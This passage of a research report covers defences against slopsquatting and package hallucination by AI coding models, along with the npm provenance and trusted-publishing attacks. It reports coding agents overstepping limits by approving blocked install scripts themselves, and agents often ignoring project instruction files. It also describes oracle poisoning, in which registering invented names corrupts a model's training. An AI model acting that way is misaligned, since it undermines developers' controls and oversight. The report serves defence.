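Neither paper measures how many confirmed malicious packages its detector would catch. Both detectors depend on information that the publisher supplies. A package's age is the only sign they use that an attacker cannot easily fake, though an attacker can publish a package and wait for it to age.

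### Waiting periods

Some installers ignore package versions only a few hours or days old, which gives scanners and researchers time to find malware before most people install it. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has applied a 24-hour wait by default since version 11, released in April 2026, according to Stéphane Robert, who checked the dates in the npm registry. npm has had a similar setting since February 2026 but leaves it off by default. The Node.js blog Adventures in Nodeland argues for combining such waits with stricter publishing controls, such as checks when a maintainer suddenly publishes from an unfamiliar device.

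A 24-hour wait is probably too short to catch most malware, if Tenable is right that detection typically takes a couple of days. A longer wait would catch more, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. npm's release notes list a new warning that appears when the wait blocks a fix, and a setting that exempts chosen packages.

Waiting periods work best against a bad new version of a popular package, which many people would otherwise install within hours. A slopsquatter can leave a package in place until the wait is over. But the wait applies to each version separately, so an attacker who publishes a harmless version first and adds malicious code later has to wait again.

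A package's age is a better test for slopsquatting than the age of its latest version. In November 2026, all 25 invented names that Churilov found registered belonged to packages less than 180 days old. An installer that required a person to review every package younger than that would have held all 25 for review, along with every legitimate new project.

### Install scripts and human approval

npm was not the first JavaScript installer to block dependencies' install scripts by default. Robert notes that pnpm did so in January 2025, eighteen months earlier, and that Bun, another installer, runs them only for packages that the project lists as trusted. GitHub (2026) explains that npm writes approved packages into the project's own configuration file, where colleagues can review them. Python's pip has an option that restricts it to pre-built packages, but does not apply it by default.

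Blocking install scripts does little against slopsquatting, because a coding agent may run the program, including the package's code, within a minute of installing the package. Blocking them helps mainly if the agent or a person notices the mistake before the program runs.

An agent may also undo the protection. Approving a script takes one command, and an agent that sees a build fail because a script did not run may reasonably decide to run that command. A company can prevent this by denying the agent permission to approve scripts or to edit the file that lists the approved ones.

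People may not check scripts much more carefully than agents do. OpenSourceMalware argues that developers who keep seeing broken builds will start approving scripts by reflex, as they did with permission prompts in browsers and operating systems. Claude Code users reject few permission requests, which is consistent with this.

Human approval is probably more useful if requests are rare and include information that helps the developer judge the package. A tool could ask only when an agent tries to install a package that the project has never used, and show the package's age, publisher and source repository. A developer who sees only a plausible name has little reason to refuse. No published study seems to have tested whether the extra information helps people catch more wrong packages.

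### Lockfiles and private mirrors

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a cryptographic hash of the package's contents. An installer that follows the lockfile ignores newer versions and rejects any package that doesn't match its recorded hash. This protects the project if an attacker later takes over one of its dependencies.

A lockfile offers no protection when an agent adds a new package, because the installer records whatever the registry returned. If a squatter owned the name, every colleague and server that installs from the lockfile gets the same malicious file. A lockfile helps against slopsquatting mainly because each new package appears as a change in the project's files. If build servers install only from the lockfile and a person reviews changes to it, the reviewer can catch an invented name before the package reaches the servers, though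 the package may already have run on the developer's machine.

A company can guard against invented package names by running a private mirror that serves only packages it has vetted, and setting its installers to use no other source. A request for an invented name then fails whether or not an attacker has registered it. An installer that still uses the public registry as well is open to dependency confusion.

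A mirror that holds only approved packages is probably the strongest defence at installation, but somebody has to vet the packages. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports figures from Bloom Security, which monitors AI agents for companies. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and up to about 350 on a developer's machine, not counting their dependencies. Most of these are presumably common packages that a company would approve once, so the number of reviews should be much smaller. The remaining requests are hard to handle because a slow review gives developers a reason to bypass the mirror.

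### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, credentials and servers a program can reach. It limits the damage a wrong package can do, but does not prevent an agent from installing one. If an agent works in a container without the developer's passwords, malicious code that runs there cannot steal them.

The protection depends on what access the agent needs for its job. An agent that tests a database connection needs the database password, and one that installs packages needs access to a registry. Restricting network access to a few known servers makes it harder for malicious code to send out stolen data, though an attacker may still be able to send it through a permitted service.

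The sandbox also protects only the environment where the agent works. If a developer deploys the agent's code, the malicious package is deployed too and runs on a server with real customers' data. A company that relies on sandboxes still needs to review new dependencies before deployment.

### What provenance proves

A package's name does not show who published it, and two newer features partly fill this gap. One is trusted publishing, in which a maintainer tells the registry which code repository and automated workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived publishing token for an attacker to steal. npm made trusted publishing generally available in July 2025.

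The second feature is provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. GitHub (2025) says that npm adds it automatically to every package released through trusted publishing, so that users can verify the package's source.

A provenance record proves where a package came from, but not that it is the right package. A slopsquatter can put malicious code in a new repository, publish from there and get a genuine record. The record helps only if the user knows which repository to expect. Provenance is therefore effective against dependency confusion, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds. A company knows which repository its own package should come from, and an outsider cannot produce a record that names that repository.

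A developer who installs a package whose name an agent invented usually has no expectation about where it should come from. In some cases, an agent could still usefully check the source. If it wants the official package for a company's weather service, for example, it can check whether the package came from that company's GitHub account. A mismatch would not prove an attack, because independent developers write many good packages for other people's services.

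### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Several attacks in 2026 involved malicious packages with valid provenance. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, which makes libraries for web developers. SLSA reports that the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the Mistral AI and UiPath scopes.

The attackers sent TanStack a proposed change, and a badly configured workflow ran their code. That code planted altered files in storage that the release workflow also used. At the next release, the planted code took the workflow's identity token from memory and published the packages. The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so a user who checked for the expected source would have accepted all 84 files.

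According to SLSA, npm's provenance meets only its Level 2, although some reports said that the records met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing key, which would have blocked this route. Even Level 3 shows only that the build service processed the source code faithfully, so malicious source code would pass.

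The attack did leave a clue outside the provenance records. Both workflow runs that published the packages failed because a test had caught a problem, but the attacker had already used the stolen token. SLSA says that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. Standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

The problem continued after May. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that the security company CloudSEK had connected another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance. In the Red Hat case, BoostSecurity notes that the public record lists one of the bad releases as coming from a branch with a random-looking name. A rule that accepted releases only from the project's main branch might have caught it, so provenance is probably more useful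 when users check its details as well as the signature.

### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that let outsiders publish new versions of other people's npm packages. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that npm identified a trusted repository only by its name and its owner's name. GitHub's identity tokens also include permanent ID numbers for the owner and the repository, but npm did not check them.

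If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. An outsider could create a repository under that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and receive permission to publish the package. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories.

The resulting provenance was valid and named the attacker's repository, which now had the maintainer's old repository name. Comparing names with the package's earlier releases would therefore not have revealed the change, but comparing the permanent numbers would have. As in slopsquatting, software accepts a name without checking who holds it now, but here no model has to make a mistake, because the package name is correct and the installer fetches the right package from the wrong publisher.

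Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages under 700 per package, and some of those downloads come from scanners and mirrors, so many of these packages probably have few real users. GitHub retires the names of some heavily used repositories, which protects part of the registry, and Bloom says it counted only names that an outsider could still claim.

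Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, GitHub confirmed it three days later, and the fix came on 2 October. npm now ties each configuration to the repository's permanent identity when the package is first published with it, and unused configurations expire after 48 hours. According to Zorz, GitHub's statement does not make clear whether this also covers configurations used to publish before the change. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

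## Defences in the prompt and during generation

Registry and installer checks act after a model has produced a wrong name. Developers and model providers can also try to prevent the error by changing what the model reads before and after it answers, or how it picks each token. Spracklen and colleagues prefer this approach because it doesn't matter who has registered a name the model never writes.

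### Retrieval

Spracklen and colleagues built their retrieval system from the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. For each package, a Llama 2 model wrote five questions that the package could help answer. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 65,000 statements, each linking a package to a topic. They stored the statements in a vector database, which finds texts with similar meanings even if the words differ. For each coding question, the system fetched the five closest statements and added them to the prompt, which then contained some real package names.

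They tried this in Python on two of their open models. The rate per mention fell from 16.14% to 12.24% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and from 26.28% to 13.40% for CodeLlama 7B.

The test probably overstated how well retrieval works. Half of the questions and the whole database came from descriptions of popular packages, so the database nearly always contained a suitable package. Somebody who needs an obscure package might get five irrelevant suggestions. A database of only popular packages is safer in one respect than one covering the whole registry, because it is unlikely to include a newly squatted package.

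### Self-refinement

To test self-refinement, Spracklen and colleagues asked each model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If it answered that one was invalid, they told it to rewrite its response without using that name, up to five times.

The rate fell to 13.04% for DeepSeek but only to 25.51% for CodeLlama. Their earlier experiment explains the difference. It gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked which were valid Python packages. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek judged names from their own output correctly more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama called most names valid, and a model that does so will rarely rewrite its answer. *Names Can Hurt* points out more generally that a model checking itself can repeat the error it is supposed to find.

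*PackMonitor* includes a second trial of both methods on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Zhao and colleagues' automated test with 1,000 rounds per set-up. The table gives the rate per mention.

| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% |
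| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% |

Self-refinement beat retrieval on four of the five models here, including CodeLlama, for which Spracklen and colleagues had found retrieval better. But part of CodeLlama's improvement came from naming fewer packages. It named 1,004 without a defence, 502 with self-refinement and 231 with both methods. The counts are also small, since its 63 invented names without a defence came from only 27 answers.

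### Decoding methods

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a decoding method uses the probabilities to choose one. The usual method picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

Djire and colleagues compared these two with retrieval, self-refinement and four more elaborate decoding methods, all on their eight small models:

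- Contrastive decoding runs a weaker model alongside the main one and favours tokens that the main model rates much higher than the weaker one does.
- DoLa makes a similar comparison between a late and an early layer of a single model, on the theory that later layers hold more factual knowledge.
- Active layer-contrastive decoding applies DoLa only at some tokens, here those where the model is uncertain.
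- Nudging lets a second model, trained to follow instructions, supply the token whenever the main model's best candidate has a probability below 40%.

None of the decoding methods looks anything up, so they can help only if the model has some information about the right name but the usual decoding method fails to produce that name.

The next table shows the eight models' average rates per mention, calculated from the paper's results. Each model counts equally, so the Python figures differ slightly from rates that pool all the package names. The last column covers tasks that contained a made-up package name.

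| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four | All four, made-up name in task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual random choice | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 59.3% |

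On ordinary tasks, retrieval had by far the lowest average rate, but it raised the rate for JavaScript in seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues suspect that the cause was their npm database or the way they searched it. They report in their abstract that retrieval lowered the rate in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, but their detailed results show that it lowered the rate in 24 and had the lowest rate of any method in 19.

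Contrastive decoding made no difference on average (29.8%), and the two layer-based methods made things worse (33.8% and 38.0%). However, results varied widely between models. The elaborate methods failed badly on the two DeepSeek models. DoLa, for example, raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's JavaScript rate from 10.2% to 88.8%. On the other six models, nudging averaged 17.1%, about the same as retrieval. A method that works on one family of models may therefore be useless or harmful on another.

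For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the published rates for greedy decoding exactly match those for random choice in each of the four languages. Random choice would almost never produce such a match, so the figures for these two models may contain an error.

### Why a low rate can mean little help

A model can have a hallucination rate of zero by suggesting no packages, or by suggesting a famous but irrelevant package for every task. Djire and colleagues therefore also measured package utility, which scores whether the suggestions are both real and relevant.

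They had created each task from the description of a real package. For each one, they built a reference set R containing that package and the k − 1 packages in the same language with the most similar descriptions. If G is the set of packages the model suggested, then

precision = |G ∩ R| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ R| / |R|

utility = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose R has five packages and the model suggests four, two of which are in R. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and utility is about 0.44. An invented name lowers precision because it can't be in R. A model that suggests nothing scores zero.

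Utility averaged 15.5 out of 100 when R contained only the original package, which the models named about 23% of the time. With ten packages in R, utility fell to 4.3 because the models rarely named more than one or two relevant packages. Utility was 21.0 when R contained the packages that the same model used in a full program for the task, but this version mostly measures how consistent a model's choices are.

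Greedy decoding had the highest utility under every version of R and also lowered the average rate of invented names, so Djire and colleagues judge it the best balance. Self-refinement came second and nudging third. The ranking omits retrieval, which had the lowest rate of invented names. This omission matters because a model could reach a rate of zero by copying the five retrieved names into every answer, whether or not they suit the task.

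The utility score is only a rough guide, because two packages can have similar descriptions but do different jobs, and a good choice outside R counts as a failure. Some such measure is still needed, since in Python nudging produced only about a fifth as many package names as the usual method.

Elaborate decoding can also damage the code. When the models wrote whole programs, greedy decoding and the usual method produced almost no syntax errors on six of the eight models. With nudging, 29% of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's Rust programs had a syntax error. Self-refinement kept the syntax clean, but it increased the number of both invented and real packages in the programs.

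A model can invent few packages and still be useful, since sticking to well-known packages is often good programming. Spracklen and colleagues found that the models that named fewer distinct packages also invented a smaller share of them, and that the best of these models scored highest on a separate test of code quality.

### When the request contains a made-up name

To test made-up package names, Djire and colleagues collected 1,000 Python names and 1,000 JavaScript names that other models had invented. They put these into prompts that told the model to install and use the package, and reused the names for Ruby and Rust.

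The average rate rose from 29.7% to 73.2%. The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 45 percentage points, but its conclusion gives 58.1, which matches the average rise for Gemma 3 4B, the model with the largest increase. Gemma 3 4B had been one of the better models on ordinary tasks, but its low rate there gave it little protection.

Decoding methods did not help (last column of the table). Once a name is in the prompt, the model is very likely to repeat it, and nothing in the decoding step checks whether it exists. Retrieval and self-refinement did better, and one or the other had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. Retrieval tended to do better on the weaker models and self-refinement on the stronger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Both still left an average rate of almost 60%, which is far too high to rely on either method.

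These names were all unregistered. If an attacker had registered one and described it well, a retrieval system that searches the whole registry could return it as a real package and strengthen the model's mistake.

### Restricting generation to a list

PackMonitor, proposed in the paper of the same name, prevents the model from writing an unlisted package name after an install command. It monitors the output during generation and intervenes only when the model writes "pip install" inside a code block. From then until the end of the line, it allows only tokens that can still lead to a name on the list.

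Suppose the list contains only "numpy", "numba" and "pandas". If the model has written "num", the next letter must be "p" or "b", and once it has written "numpy", it can only end the name. PackMonitor stores the whole list as a deterministic finite automaton, which records what can follow each partial name. Because one token can cover several letters, it also indexes the model's vocabulary by spelling to find every token that fits.

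The model gives each token v a score ℓ(v). If A is the set of allowed tokens, the probability of choosing v becomes

P(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), summed over all u in A

for tokens in A, and exactly zero for all others.

The researchers used all 706,618 names on PyPI as the list. In the test that produced the results in the table of retrieval and self-refinement, the five models named 7,155 packages with PackMonitor and invented none. DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama also invented none on Spracklen and colleagues' questions. Scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, did not change for any model. This is reassuring about ordinary code, but HumanEval does not measure the quality of package suggestions, because it asks for short functions and rarely calls for an install command.

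PackMonitor added 7% to 28% to response time, or 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Retrieval added 10% to 70%, and self-refinement 5% to 94%. Building the map for 700,000 names takes about 4.4 seconds, but the system does this once and then reloads the saved map in under a tenth of a second.

### What "zero" means

The zero follows almost by definition, because the test counts a name as invented if it is not on PyPI, and PackMonitor lets the model write only names that are. *PackMonitor* states that the guarantee depends on the package list being correct and complete.

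A complete list of PyPI packages includes any that squatters have already registered. The researchers recommend refreshing the list regularly to cover new packages, but each refresh also adds new squats. An old list excludes those squats until the next refresh, but it also misses legitimate new packages. It may also contain names that PyPI has since removed, some of which outsiders may be able to register.

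The second problem is that the model may end up with a real but unsuitable package. PackMonitor blocks the tokens that would complete an unlisted name, without indicating to the model that the package doesn't exist. The model then has to finish with a listed name that starts with the letters it has already written. It cannot abandon the command, because the rules require at least one package name after "pip install". An unregistered name would otherwise have produced a harmless error, but the developer may now install an unrelated package from a stranger. *PackMonitor* reports how many packages the models recommended but not whether they suited the task. For CodeLlama the number rose from 1,004 to 1,514, which the paper does not explain.

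A shorter list would make the guarantee much more valuable. PackMonitor allows a company to use its own list of approved packages, and the model could then never write an install command for anything else. A private mirror has a similar effect, but the model gets an error later instead of an approved name at the start. However, the model would be more likely to choose an unsuitable package, since a short list often has nothing that fits.

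PackMonitor's zero result also covers only install commands in a chat, and few answers contain one. The tool does not check package names in import lines or in a project's list of dependencies. The researchers have not tested it inside a coding agent.

### From small models to current agents

All of these trials used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the agents that most developers use now. The leading models that Churilov tested in April 2026 invented about 5% or less of the packages they named, so a defence has fewer errors to remove. The remaining errors may be harder to fix, because many of them are names that all five models invented, probably after learning them from the same public text. A model that has learned a wrong name as a fact would presumably confirm it when asked.

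Self-checking may work better with more capable models. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of Spracklen and colleagues' four models at spotting invented names, and self-refinement worked best on the largest of Djire and colleagues' models. Perhaps current models would catch most of their own inventions if asked to check, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Retrieval probably carries over best to coding agents, since many can already search. Web search removed most of the wrong repository owners in the tests by Spira and colleagues. Decoding methods change how the model picks tokens, so only whoever runs the model can use them. A company that uses a commercial model through its provider's service generally can't install something like PackMonitor, though the provider could.

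### Written instructions

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to verify package names before installing anything. Developers usually put such rules in a project file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code puts the file's text in a message directly after its own system prompt, with a strongly worded note that the model must follow it exactly. Codex puts it in a user message marked as instructions. In both cases the rules are only text that the model reads. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nothing in the file confirms that the agent followed them, so a developer may not notice when it didn't.

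Agents often fail to follow such rules. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched 621 instruction files with 6,541 changes that agents had made to 268 real projects. They generated a small program to check each instruction and could apply 2,053 of these programs to at least one change. On average, agents complied 59.8% of the time, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. Average compliance was 66.0% for GitHub's Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. For the 18 security instructions that the team could check, it was 58.6%.

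These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and when the researchers inspected a sample of the checking programs by hand, only 71% worked correctly. The study also has no comparison group, so it may count an agent as following a rule when the agent would have done the same thing without it.

More importantly, the method can't test an instruction to verify package names, because it covers only the files an agent changed and a registry lookup doesn't show up in them. Voria and colleagues excluded instructions such as "run the linter" for the same reason. The 59.8% figure therefore shows that agents often ignore written rules, but it doesn't estimate how often they would ignore an instruction to verify package names.

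*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* has more direct evidence, because its researchers watched what agents installed. Security prompts helped, but only against the kind of problem they mentioned. In one comparison, agents caught packages pinned to versions with known vulnerabilities in 2 of 10 runs, and in all 10 when the prompt mentioned versions. This suggests that the agents could check versions but usually didn't unless prompted. A general request to be careful may therefore achieve little, and a rule about package names won't protect against an untrusted registry.

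*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a study of outdated versions of real packages, uses the most current models of any of these studies. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide for AI code assistants recommends a prompt telling the agent to prefer the latest stable release. Sharma and colleagues consider this weak because a prompt cannot force the agent to comply, and they instead built a tool that blocks outdated or non-existent dependencies. They did not measure how well the recommended prompt works.

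Agents sometimes look up dependencies without being told to. In a test with well-known packages, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the registry before writing the dependency in 24 of 30 runs on Java projects, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14 of 30. With GitHub Actions, the plugins that automate software builds, neither model looked up a version, and all 60 runs used an outdated one. For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest version automatically, and none of their choices was outdated.

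An instruction to check the registry probably matters most where the agent's usual tools don't already do it. Even then, a lookup does not guarantee that the agent will choose a current version. In one run, DeepSeek saw the newest release of a database package but chose a much older one because it seemed more predictable.

An agent told only to confirm that a package exists will approve a squatted one. It would be better to tell the agent to find the package name in the official documentation of the project it wants to use, and to stop and ask if it can't. No published study seems to have tested either instruction on names that models invent.

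Spira and colleagues propose two stronger measures for companies that build agents, but have tested neither. The first is to give the agent's planning component a few worked examples of searching before fetching. The second is to block the fetching tool until a search has taken place. A model may ignore the examples, which are still a kind of instruction, but the block doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

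## Defences in training

Unlike retrieval, decoding rules and written instructions, training changes the model's parameters, so it can reduce invented names even where nobody checks for them. But it can also damage the model's other skills, which depend on the same parameters, and the parameters stop changing when training ends.

### Retraining on real package names

Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Spracklen and colleagues reused the answers from their main experiment, filtered out the invented package names, and fine-tuned two of their open models on the remaining 560,000 samples. Each sample paired a question or a piece of code with a list of packages. The table shows the results, including those for fine-tuning combined with retrieval and self-refinement.

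| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per mention, no defence | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Rate per mention, fine-tuned | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| Rate per mention, all three methods | 2.40% | 9.32% |
| HumanEval score, original model | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| HumanEval score, fine-tuned | 25.3% | 16.4% |

Fine-tuning lowered the rate far more than either of the other methods did alone, and adding both to it lowered the rate by only about another tenth. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model had a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 16 models in the study.

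However, the fine-tuned DeepSeek model also solved only half as many HumanEval problems as before. The paper's abstract says that the defences maintain code quality, and its discussion notes that the model's 25.3% is still close to Mistral 7B's score. Few people who chose DeepSeek to write code would accept such a large drop in exchange for fewer invented packages. The drop may come from the training examples, which had the model reply with lists of packages and never write programs. CodeLlama's score fell less, but it was lower to begin with.

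The training samples came from the same experiment as the test questions, and the researchers do not say they set any questions aside for testing. Some of the improvement may therefore apply only to questions the models had already seen.

### Unlearning invented names

Two members of that team later worked on a more targeted method. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call it adaptive unlearning. Unlearning is training that makes chosen outputs less likely. Their version works in a loop:

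1. The model answers a set of programming questions several times, then lists the packages that its code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index. It marks every token as part of a real name, part of an invented name, or other text.
3. Training raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones, and keeps the other text close to what the model wrote before.
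4. After several passes over the same answers, the model writes new ones. When a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues on the new wording.

Step 3 uses a different formula for each kind of token. For real names and other text, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. For an invented name, the loss simplifies to

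log(1 + r^β)

where r is the name's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant that controls the strength of the suppression. At the start r is 1 and the loss is log 2. As the name becomes unlikely, r and the loss both approach zero, so the pressure fades. An older method, gradient ascent, keeps pushing the probability down without such a limit and can damage the rest of the model.

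The researchers tested both methods on two DeepSeek Coder models. The coding score is the average of four programming benchmarks.

| | 7B model, invented | 7B model, coding | 16B model, invented | 16B model, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.23% | 66.98% | 27.75% | 77.40% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95% | 13.75% | 77.35% |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57% | 6.13% | 73.17% |

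Adaptive unlearning had the lowest rates and did not reduce the smaller model's coding ability. The larger model lost about four points on average and eight on HumanEval. The researchers suspect this is because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, which spreads the training thinly, but they did not test this. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate with almost no loss of coding ability, so a cautious company might prefer it.

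The paper describes the change as confined to package names, but its measurements only partly support this. On the 7B model, adaptive unlearning shifted the probabilities about 18 times as much for package questions as for ordinary code, which the paper treats as the sign of a well-targeted method. By the same measurements, gradient ascent had a ratio of about 49. Adaptive unlearning also shifted the model's responses to general instructions about 70% as much as its responses to package questions.

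The test was also narrow. The researchers trained on 20 questions, chosen because they drew many invented names, and tested on 40 that ChatGPT had written by rewording those 20. This shows how the model responds when a victim words the same question differently, but not how it behaves on a new task. Rewording the questions during training helped. The rate was 3.9% after six rounds of rewording, compared with 10.7% or 12.7% without it (the paper gives both figures).

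One of the paper's examples shows the limits of checking names against a package list. For a question about web servers, training pushed the probability of two invented names towards zero and raised that of two real ones, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", to near certainty. But "wsgiref" is a module in Python's standard library, so nobody needs to install it. It passes the check because PyPI has a package of that name.

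### Whether the improvement carries over to code

Adaptive unlearning was tested on package lists that the models gave on request, and most of the names in the fine-tuning study also came from such lists. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, checked whether improvements on lists extend to other tasks. Their method, BOUND, finds the five parts of a model that most influence its preference for invented names over real ones. It then trains a small add-on for those parts, averaging 731 kilobytes, and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

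They edited three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50 questions at a time. Each question had led the model to invent names in more than half of its attempts, so the starting rates are high. The table gives the average rate of invented names per mention.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Listing packages, questions used for editing | 44.6% | 9.0% |
| Listing packages, new questions | 44.2% | 15.3% |
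| Writing install commands, new questions | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing code, new questions | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The benefit shrank as the task differed more from the training examples. When DeepSeek Coder was writing code, its rate of invented names fell only from 26.4% to 25.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that invented names often enter code through import lines, which the editing affects less directly. The earlier results for fine-tuning and unlearning may therefore overstate how much either method would help a user who asks for a program. BOUND did little damage to general ability, changing HumanEval scores by at most 1.4 points.

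The same study supports the suspicion about questions seen in training. When the team fine-tuned all of DeepSeek Coder's parameters on the 50 questions, its rate fell to 1.9% on those questions but only to 21.4% on new ones. On install commands, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 invented no packages because they had almost stopped naming any. With only 50 questions against 560,000 samples, the study doesn't refute the 2024 result, but it shows that a model can reach a low rate after fine-tuning by becoming useless for the task.

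### When an attacker registers the name first

All of these methods depend on a package list to tell real names from invented ones. *LLM Ghostbusters* describes how an attacker could exploit this, and calls the attack oracle poisoning. The oracle is the program that checks the names.

If a model often invents a certain name and an attacker registers it before the developer saves a copy of PyPI's index, a check against that copy will mark the name as real. Training will then make the model recommend the attacker's package more often. The training loop would not reveal the problem, because the attacker's registration looks like any other new package. The poisoned training affects everyone who uses the model until the next update, whereas an installer that accepts a squatted name harms one user at a time.

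Churilov points out that the necessary conditions exist but are rare, since only about 1% of invented names were registered within six months. That average could mislead if attackers began to target training, because they would pick the names that models repeat most, which also come up most often in a training loop. They do not seem to be doing so yet, as only one of the 104 names invented by all five models in his study was registered in that time.

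The researchers propose auditing the saved index for malicious registrations before training. The BOUND study has a rule that takes less work, though the study used it to measure errors fairly. It counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training data ended. A malicious package registered after that cutoff therefore still counts as invented, and nobody has to inspect it. However, legitimate packages first released after the cutoff also count as invented, so training pushes the model away from them. A developer could avoid this by leaving all packages first released after the cutoff out of training, so the model learns neither to prefer nor to avoid them.

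### Preference training against invented functions

Another approach trains the model to prefer a right answer over a wrong one to the same question. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, tried this on small models that complete code as a programmer types. They took real lines of code from GitHub and had three OpenAI models write a plausible wrong version of each, with an invented import, function, parameter or variable. This produced about 100,000 pairs without running any code.

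One study compared three ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring each by the share of completions that exactly matched what the developer had written.

| Training | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers only | 61.7% |
| ORPO, which learns the right answer and a preference together | 62.4% |
| DPO, which learns only the preference | 24.2% |

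Training on wrong answers as well as real code added almost nothing. Fine-tuning on real code alone did as well as ORPO, and DPO made the model worse, partly because the model kept writing past the end of the gap it was meant to fill. For import lines, fine-tuning raised exact matches from 39.4% to 65.6%. Cutting off the original model's surplus lines raised its score to 48.8%, so about nine points of the gain came from learning where to stop.

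These scores don't measure how often a model invents things, since a completion can differ from the developer's line and still be correct. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters also lost general ability, with its exact matches on multi-line completions falling from 27.1% to 11.0%. The training examples were mostly one line long, and the smaller model seems to have learned to keep all its completions short.

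### Why leading models have not improved more

Training can cut the rate by more than 80% in small models, but the leading models of April 2026 still invented package names about as often as the best model of 2024. Churilov suggests that companies may have got nearly all they can from cleaning up their training data, and that their later training has become similar. *LLM Ghostbusters* argues that making models larger doesn't remove hallucinations, and that reinforcement learning mostly changes which answers a model prefers rather than what it knows.

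Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests them. Shared errors in public text probably matter at least as much, because a model that learns the same text more thoroughly also learns its wrong names more thoroughly. The comparison is also flawed because GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's leading model, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are smaller, cheaper models in their families. Ordinary programming tasks produced almost no invented names in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, so companies that test on such tasks may see little to fix.

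Model developers' publications on hallucination mostly concern factual questions. According to *LLM Ghostbusters*, OpenAI reported improvements of 45% to 80% on factual benchmarks for GPT-5, and Anthropic and Google also discussed hallucination prominently in their documents for Claude 4 and Gemini 3. No developer seems to have published how often its models invent packages. Spracklen and colleagues sent their 2024 findings to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI and had received no reply when they published.

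A developer could start with the names that all five models in Churilov's study invented. They make up a large part of the invented mentions in his data, so training a model to replace only those names with the right packages could remove much of the problem. He plans to share each model's results with its provider.

### Packages published after the cutoff

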